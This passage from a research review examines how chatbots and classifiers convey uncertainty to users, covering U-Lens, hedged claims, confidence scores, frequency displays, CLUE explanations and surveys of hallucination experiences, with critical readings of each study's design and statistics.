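where *z* is a weighted sum of six signals, including the target's length and its most uncertain token, plus an adjustment for the type of target. If *z* is −1, the probability of support is 27% and the priority is 0.73. Mei and colleagues chose the weights with the help of GPT-5.4, which had used web searches to label 7,059 targets from 150 answers. In answers that they had kept aside for testing, the scores had an AUC of 0.73, about as good as the models' own confidence in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments.

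The evaluation had 18 participants, aged 18 to 26. Each had to check a long answer before passing it to an imaginary teammate, once with U-Lens and once with a simpler display that labelled the support for every sentence as low, medium or high. They could make only five checks per answer.

Participants took 22 minutes on average with U-Lens, compared with 29 with the simpler display. With U-Lens, they also wasted fewer of their five checks on claims that were correct (0.13 on average, compared with 1.75), wrote better notes for the teammate (3.59 out of 5, compared with 2.75) and found the work less demanding. They correctly judged 72.5% of the claims they checked, compared with 62.5%, but this difference was not significant.

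U-Lens clearly helped participants find errors, but its precision is surprisingly high. Of the targets they inspected with it, 92% contained real errors. Only 19% of targets in the test answers were unsupported, and an AUC of 0.73 would suggest that perhaps four in ten of the top quarter were wrong. The answers chosen for the evaluation may have suited the tool unusually well, or the researchers may have counted errors more generously there.

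The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the level of detail, because the simpler display had no ranking, explanations or suggested checks and relied on sentence scores with an AUC of only 0.65. In interviews, many participants said they used the ranking to decide where to start, and 17 of the 18 said the cards helped them see what was in question. One valued a simple explanation, that the answer might have confused two locations.

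### What happens to the unmarked claims

Mei and colleagues measured how often people's checks found an error, but not how many errors people missed. Several participants worried about missing errors. One said there was "no way" they would verify a sentence that U-Lens had not marked, and another spent extra time looking for problems outside the marked parts.

Unmarked claims deserve more trust than marked ones if the marking is reasonably accurate. Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, four of them wrong, and a tool marks five claims as uncertain, three of them wrong. The other 15 contain one error, so their error rate is about 7%, compared with 20% for the whole answer. Users would still be wrong to assume that every unmarked claim is correct.

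*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents another method for scoring parts of an answer, warns that users may assume someone has checked the unmarked text. The danger is greatest for mistakes that the model repeats every time, because methods that compare repeated answers don't mark them.

### From coloured text to hedged claims

A well-placed hedge can partly replace a coloured mark. "Possibly in 1755" shows which detail is doubtful without any special display, and people see it as they read. "It possibly burned down in 1755" is less clear, because it could mean that the fire itself is in doubt. Like coloured marks, hedges would also be much less useful if every claim had one. And because readers take plain statements as confident, as Zhou and colleagues found, a hedge on one claim could make the claims around it look more certain than they are.

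Models have been slow to hedge this selectively. In *UNCLE* (2025), researchers told models to express uncertainty about anything they were unsure of in long answers. GPT-4 did so for 6% of the facts it didn't know and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 1%. These are old models, and MetaFaith has since shown that better instructions can get models to hedge more. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a way to train models to hedge individual claims. The researchers estimate a model's confidence in each assertion, choose a phrase to match, and have another model add the phrase to the sentence. They then train the original model on the rewritten answers.

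Do and Geyer ran the closest test of such wording on users, with 148 people at their own company. Each participant read four of the biographies in one of five versions. The first was ChatGPT's original text. The second highlighted the wrong facts in orange, and the third highlighted the right ones in blue. The fourth replaced wrong facts with "[..]", and the fifth made them vague, changing "moving to Paris in 1950" to "moving to another country in the 1950s", for example. Participants then judged whether a statement about the person was true, and could follow a link to Wikipedia.

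| | Plain | Wrong facts in orange | Right facts in blue | Wrong facts removed | Wrong facts made vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the statement correctly | 78% | 66% | 78% | 86% | 90% |
| Belief that the system is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.22 | 3.23 | 3.31 | 3.87 | 3.87 |
| Opened the link | 58% | 37% | 60% | 59% | 56% |

People judged statements significantly better when facts were vague or missing than when the text had orange highlights. They also trusted the system more than in any of the other three versions, which was justified because the errors were gone. The low score for orange highlights is odd because they marked the errors. Some readers may have mistaken them for emphasis, but the difference between the highlighted and plain versions was not significant.

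A vague claim such as "which burned down in the 1750s" is safer than "which burned down in 1755", but unlike a hedge, it doesn't tell the user that the model had a particular year in mind and doubted it. The user also loses a date that is probably right, whereas "possibly in 1755" would give them the date and show that it is uncertain. The vague version may also have made the judging task easier, because the false statements no longer appeared in the text participants had just read.

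A chatbot would also struggle to match these results. Do and Geyer knew which facts were wrong because people had checked them, and they corrected the vague sentences by hand. A model that relied on its own confidence would make some true facts vague and leave some false ones specific.

None of these experiments compared an ordinary hedge on one claim with the same hedge at the start of the answer. Researchers could test this with the lighthouse answer by asking people how confident they are in each of the six claims and recording which ones they look up. They would also need a group that sees no hedge, to find out whether "possibly in 1755" makes people too sure of 1703.

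## Whether awareness of uncertainty brings understanding of the system

A hedge such as "possibly in 1755" hints at where the system fails, so users could plausibly learn its weaknesses from hedges. But a user could also doubt each hedged answer individually and never notice what those answers have in common.

### What an experiment would have to show

Suppose a chatbot often gets dates wrong but rarely names, and hedges accordingly. An experiment on whether its hedges teach people about this weakness would need four steps:

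1. Researchers randomly assign people to read the chatbot's answers either with the hedges or without them.
2. As people read, the researchers measure their awareness by asking how likely each answer is to be right and which part may be wrong.
3. People then see new questions and predict which ones the chatbot will get wrong.
4. The researchers analyse whether people's awareness explains how well they predict.

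People must not see any hedges in the third step, or they could score well just by spotting the word "possibly" again. The hedges they saw earlier must also reflect the chatbot's real weaknesses. Kim and colleagues placed their hedges at random, which may be why people's self-rated understanding didn't change.

The analysis in the last step splits the effect of the hedges into two parts:

effect of hedges on understanding = *a* × *b* + *c*

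In this formula, *a* is how much the hedges raise awareness, *b* is how much better aware people predict than unaware people who saw the same wording, and *c* is any effect of the hedges that doesn't come through awareness. Suppose the hedges make an extra 40% of people aware of the doubtful dates, and aware people predict 10 percentage points more of the chatbot's results correctly. Awareness then accounts for 0.4 × 10, or 4 points. If the group with hedges does 5 points better overall, the remaining point has another cause, perhaps that the hedges made people read more slowly.

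Even if people who are more aware of uncertainty also understand the system better, awareness may not be the cause. Suppose 80 of 100 careful people notice the hedges, but only 20 of 100 careless people do. Careful people predict 70% of the results correctly and careless people 50%, whether or not they notice the hedges. Those who notice will then average 66% and the others 54%, even though noticing did not improve anyone's predictions. Understanding could also lead to awareness, since someone who already knows that chatbots invent dates will be quick to notice a hedge on one.

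Assigning the wording at random makes *a* trustworthy but doesn't fully solve this problem, because *b* still comes from comparing people who became aware with people who didn't, and they may differ in other ways. Researchers could test beforehand how much people know about chatbots, and add a group that sees the same hedges in bold. If bold type made more people notice the hedges and improved the group's predictions, carefulness could not explain the improvement.

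If people's scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, such an experiment would also need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference.

A search found no chatbot experiments that measured both awareness and understanding and reported a link between them. The closest evidence comes mostly from simpler AI systems.

### Confidence scores and explanations

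*Why not both?*, from 2023, randomly assigned 112 people from the United States to different displays and then tested their understanding. Its AI was a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, so the results may not carry over to chatbots. Participants guessed whether a person earned more than $100,000 a year from eight facts, such as age, education and occupation. They then saw the classifier's prediction, which was right 75% of the time, and could change their guess. They played 12 practice rounds with feedback, then 16 rounds without feedback.

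Each of the four groups saw more information than the one before:

- The first saw only the prediction.
- The next also saw the classifier's confidence in it, as a percentage.
- Another also saw the classifier's track record, which was 91% right when it predicted less than $100,000 and 59% right when it predicted more.
- The last also saw charts of which facts had influenced this prediction most, and which mattered most in general.

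No group saw explanations without confidence scores, so the experiment can't show what explanations do alone.

In every round, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the classifier's decision-making. At the end, they took a nine-question multiple-choice test. The table shows how many more questions each group answered correctly, on average, than the group that saw only predictions. An asterisk marks a significant difference.

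| Part of the test | Questions | Confidence | Confidence and track record | Confidence, track record and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which facts matter most and least in general | 2 | −0.14 | 0.00 | +0.96* |
| Which fact mattered most for one person | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.64* |
| Which change would reverse a prediction | 2 | −0.04 | −0.14 | +0.89* |
| What the classifier would predict | 2 | +0.25 | +0.14 | +0.50* |
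| Whether a prediction was wrong | 2 | +0.25 | +0.04 | −0.04 |

Confidence scores alone did not significantly improve people's results on any part of the test. The researchers did not measure awareness directly, but people who saw only the predictions and these scores must have noticed the scores, because they reported relying on the classifier about 10% more when it was confident than when it was not. So they probably had some awareness of the classifier's uncertainty without understanding the classifier any better.

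The experiment was too small to rule out a large benefit from confidence scores. With about 28 people per group, the estimated effect on spotting errors ranges from a quarter of a question worse to three-quarters of a question better.

Explanations improved scores on every part of the test except spotting errors. Some of the gain came from reading answers off the charts, but people who saw the charts also became better at working out what would change a prediction, which the charts did not show. Spotting errors is the part closest to knowing when a system fails. Someone who learns that the classifier gives a lot of weight to education can predict its verdict on a badly paid graduate without recognising that the verdict is wrong. The researchers suggest that all groups did about equally well at spotting errors because the main task had already given everyone practice in judging predictions.

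The group with explanations also had an advantage over the others. Its members went through a tutorial on the charts and had to answer at least two of three questions about them correctly to take part. This requirement may have excluded some people who would have done badly on the final test.

Participants' ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to what they had learned. People who saw explanations rated their understanding about 8% higher than people who saw confidence scores without explanations. But they did not rate it significantly higher than people who saw only predictions, even though that group did much worse on the test. No one without explanations could say which fact had mattered most for a particular person, although a few should have guessed correctly by chance. These participants had probably assumed that the classifier reasoned as they did.

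People also felt they understood the classifier better when it was confident, and best when they were confident too. Making people more aware of a system's uncertainty could therefore lead them to rate their own understanding lower, even if they had learned something.

Other research also suggests that confidence scores and explanations serve different purposes. Warren and colleagues, who ran the test with 5,151 chatbot users, cite an earlier finding that the two have complementary effects on how accurately people predict a model's output. *Fostering Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration through Explainable AI and Uncertainty Quantification* (Schauer and Schnurr, 2025) included the group missing from *Why not both?*. Participants predicted credit scores using AI advice accompanied by explanations, uncertainty information, both or neither. Only the combination significantly improved their accuracy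 and trust.

Explanations can also mislead some users. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when an AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations of the individual prediction reduced overreliance among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, but increased it among people who do. Perhaps those who enjoy it found reasons to believe the explanation, although we might equally expect a plausible-looking explanation to persuade people who think less about it.

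### Percentages and frequencies

People may fail to learn from confidence scores because they find percentages hard to use. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) tested this with 50 people who judged whether skin marks in 15 photographs were cancerous. After answering, participants saw an image classifier's verdict, which was right for 12 of the photographs, and could change their answer.

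One group saw no confidence information. Another saw the classifier's raw confidence, such as 82%, and a third saw a percentage that the researchers had corrected to better match the classifier's accuracy, such as 72%. The last group saw the corrected figure as a frequency. For a 72% verdict of "benign", they read that the AI would predict 72 of 100 similar samples to be benign, and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign.

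When people disagreed with the AI, only those who saw its confidence as frequencies were more likely to switch to its answer when that confidence was higher. Among people who saw either kind of percentage, the AI's confidence had no detectable effect on switching. When the AI agreed with a person's wrong answer, people without confidence information became 13 points more confident on a 0-to-100 scale, while those who saw frequencies became about 3 points less confident.

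Cao and colleagues attribute this to frequencies being easier to understand, but their display also showed two numbers where the others showed one, and it exaggerated differences in confidence. The second number was roughly the confidence squared. A 90% verdict would appear as 90 and 81, and a 60% verdict as 60 and 36, so a 30-point difference in confidence became a 45-point difference in the second number. A simpler frequency, such as "72 out of 100 verdicts like this are right", might not have had the same effect.

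None of the displays clearly reduced overreliance. When the AI was wrong and people had started with the right answer, they switched to the wrong one in 44% of cases without confidence information, 50% with raw percentages, 61% with corrected percentages and 57% with frequencies. Each figure comes from 18 to 24 cases, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

The AI's errors also show why following its confidence could not have helped much. It was wrong on three photographs, with raw confidence of 94%, 82% and 64%. In the one where its confidence was 94%, it called a cancer benign, although 86% of participants had recognised the cancer before seeing its verdict. Someone who took that confidence seriously would have had good reason to switch to the wrong answer. To keep the right answer, they would have needed to know what kinds of cancer the AI tends to miss, which they could not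 learn from its confidence.

The researchers did not test whether people had learned this. At the end, they asked everyone who had seen confidence information to rate the statement "I understood the model confidence in the suggestions" from 1 to 5. The averages were 3.31 for raw percentages, 3.77 for corrected percentages and 3.54 for frequencies, but the differences were not significant. The statement is about the display rather than when the AI fails. The people whose decisions followed the AI's confidence most closely did not rate their understanding of it highest.

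### Telling users why the system is uncertain

A number or a hedge expresses a degree of doubt without explaining it. One of the 12 readers whom Mei and colleagues interviewed before building U-Lens suggested that the model "could explain why it is uncertain". A reason might also teach users more about the system. If a chatbot repeatedly says that its sources disagree about dates, users can remember that pattern, whereas "60%" could result from any kind of weakness.

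Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, developed a method called CLUE that generates such reasons. A language model reads a claim and two or more pieces of evidence, then decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. CLUE measures the model's uncertainty by the entropy of the probabilities *P* it gives these verdicts:

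uncertainty = −Σ *P* × log *P*

If the model gives the three verdicts probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, the uncertainty is 0.94. With 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, it is 0.23. CLUE then examines which passages the model linked most strongly when choosing its verdict, and a second model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. Finally, the first model explains how the three most important pairs affect its certainty.

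These explanations are useful for learning about the model only if they reflect what makes it uncertain. To test this, Sun and colleagues inserted random words into the claims and evidence, and checked whether explanations were more likely to mention the words that changed the model's uncertainty most. For explanations from an ordinary prompt, the correlation was between −0.13 and −0.03, so they were slightly less likely to mention the influential words than the others. CLUE raised the correlation to between 0.01 and 0.10, which is still very weak, although a test based on single inserted words may miss part of the connection.

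Twelve people then ranked explanations of 40 claims. Sun and colleagues report that the raters put CLUE's explanations first 67% to 78% of the time, depending on the criterion, and the ordinary ones first 24% to 34% of the time. But each ranking included two versions of CLUE and one ordinary explanation, and the percentages for CLUE appear to combine both versions. If so, random ranking would have put a CLUE explanation first 67% of the time. The raters did so 68% of the time for overall quality, which shows almost no preference, and 73% of the time for helpfulness, only a little better than chance.

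The same researchers then tested whether explanations of uncertainty help people decide when to use a fact-checking system. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), they showed 208 people eight claims. Each claim came with a language model's verdict of true or false, the model's certainty as a percentage and two pieces of evidence that participants could open. Participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong.

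One group also saw reasons for the model's uncertainty, another saw reasons for its verdict, and the third saw an "explanation" that only repeated the verdict and the percentage.

| | Reasons for uncertainty | Reasons for verdict | Number only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Rated the explanations helpful (1–5) | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.32 |
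| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |

People rated both kinds of reasons as more helpful than the number alone. This was expected, since the group given only the number was rating a sentence that told them nothing new. People rated reasons for uncertainty no higher than reasons for the verdict, so they may just have liked having more text about the evidence. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they used right and wrong verdicts.

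One of the claims was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The model judged it false with 31% certainty. One piece of evidence had a headline denying that a professor had said this. The explanation listed the headline as evidence against the claim, but listed the words the headline quoted as evidence for the claim. A careful reader could learn from this that the model can mistake a quotation of a false claim for support, and could expect the same error with other articles that debunk rumours.

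Users could not learn this from the 31% figure, which was also easy to misread. The researchers calculated certainty from entropy, so 31% was not the probability that the verdict was right. If certainty was 1 minus the entropy in bits, for example, 31% would correspond to a probability of about 81%. A user who took 31% as the chance that "false" was right would have reason to think "true" was the better answer, since there were only two possible verdicts.

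It is unclear how many people learned anything general from the reasons. One participant could sometimes "spot errors in the AI's logic", but another found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory. The researchers did not ask people to predict the model's errors on new claims. People probably like reasons more than a degree of certainty alone, but neither study tested whether they learn more from them.

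People who saw reasons were also less likely to open all the evidence, so they seem to have relied on the reasons in place of some checking. This did no visible harm, perhaps because the researchers had tidied up the explanations and made the evidence easy to open. With less accurate explanations, people who skipped the evidence could miss more errors.

In the experiment, people who trusted the system less used the evidence more (a correlation of −0.29), but the correlation can't show which caused the other. Both directions are plausible, since one participant described checking because of distrust, while another trusted the system less after finding that its verdict contradicted the evidence.

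Another correlation in the study can't be right as published. Across all three groups combined, people who trusted the system more were more likely to use its verdicts (a correlation of 0.43), but within each group they were less likely to (between −0.17 and −0.35). Differences between the groups can't explain this reversal, because all three had similar levels of trust and use. The researchers probably reversed the scoring of people's choices in one of the two analyses.

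### Learning from errors

Users can also learn that a chatbot makes mistakes by noticing one themselves, without hedges or scores. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as plausible facts. Of the 187 who used chatbots, 82% knew about hallucinations, 68% said they had encountered one, and 14% weren't sure whether they had.

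Many of these users had become warier with experience. About 31% reported a large loss of trust and 20% a small one, while 49% reported no change. One participant recalled being "almost naively" confident that ChatGPT would answer everything correctly. Another had gone back to searching with Google. About 38% said they always checked the chatbot's answers, and another 51% sometimes did.

A few people first learned about hallucinations from an example in the survey. One wrote that "every answer AI has ever given me" now made them feel insecure. This person had learned that answers can be wrong but not which ones to doubt, so they still didn't understand when the system fails.

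Other participants distinguished between tasks. One thought it fairly safe to have ChatGPT shorten or rearrange their own writing because they could judge the result, which shows some understanding of when errors do damage. A quarter of participants decided whether to check an answer based on how much a mistake would matter. That is sensible, but it doesn't require knowing how likely the chatbot is to make one.

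Ryser and colleagues conclude that hallucinations lead people to adjust their trust to the situation instead of losing it altogether. Participants' accounts fit this conclusion, but the survey can't show that they adjusted their trust correctly, because it did not measure how often ChatGPT gave them correct answers. It also relied on self-reports, and some participants who claimed to check every answer also admitted relying on ChatGPT's summaries without checking.

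The errors people catch may also give them a misleading picture of the system. Among participants who had encountered hallucinations, 58% said they recognised these errors mainly by the poor quality of the content, such as contradictions. But an invented date in a well-written answer has no such flaw. Suppose a chatbot makes ten absurd errors and ten plausible ones, and a user catches eight of the absurd ones and one of the plausible ones. Eight of the nine errors the user caught were absurd, so the user may conclude that any answer that looks sensible is trustworthy.

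Ryser and colleagues advise users to rely partly on intuition, especially when they can't check an answer, but warn that intuition can mislead. Players in Zhou and colleagues' game learned after every round whether the answer was right, so they found out about even plausible errors. Without such feedback, faithful hedges could draw users' attention to some plausible errors they would otherwise miss, provided the model was unsure of those answers.
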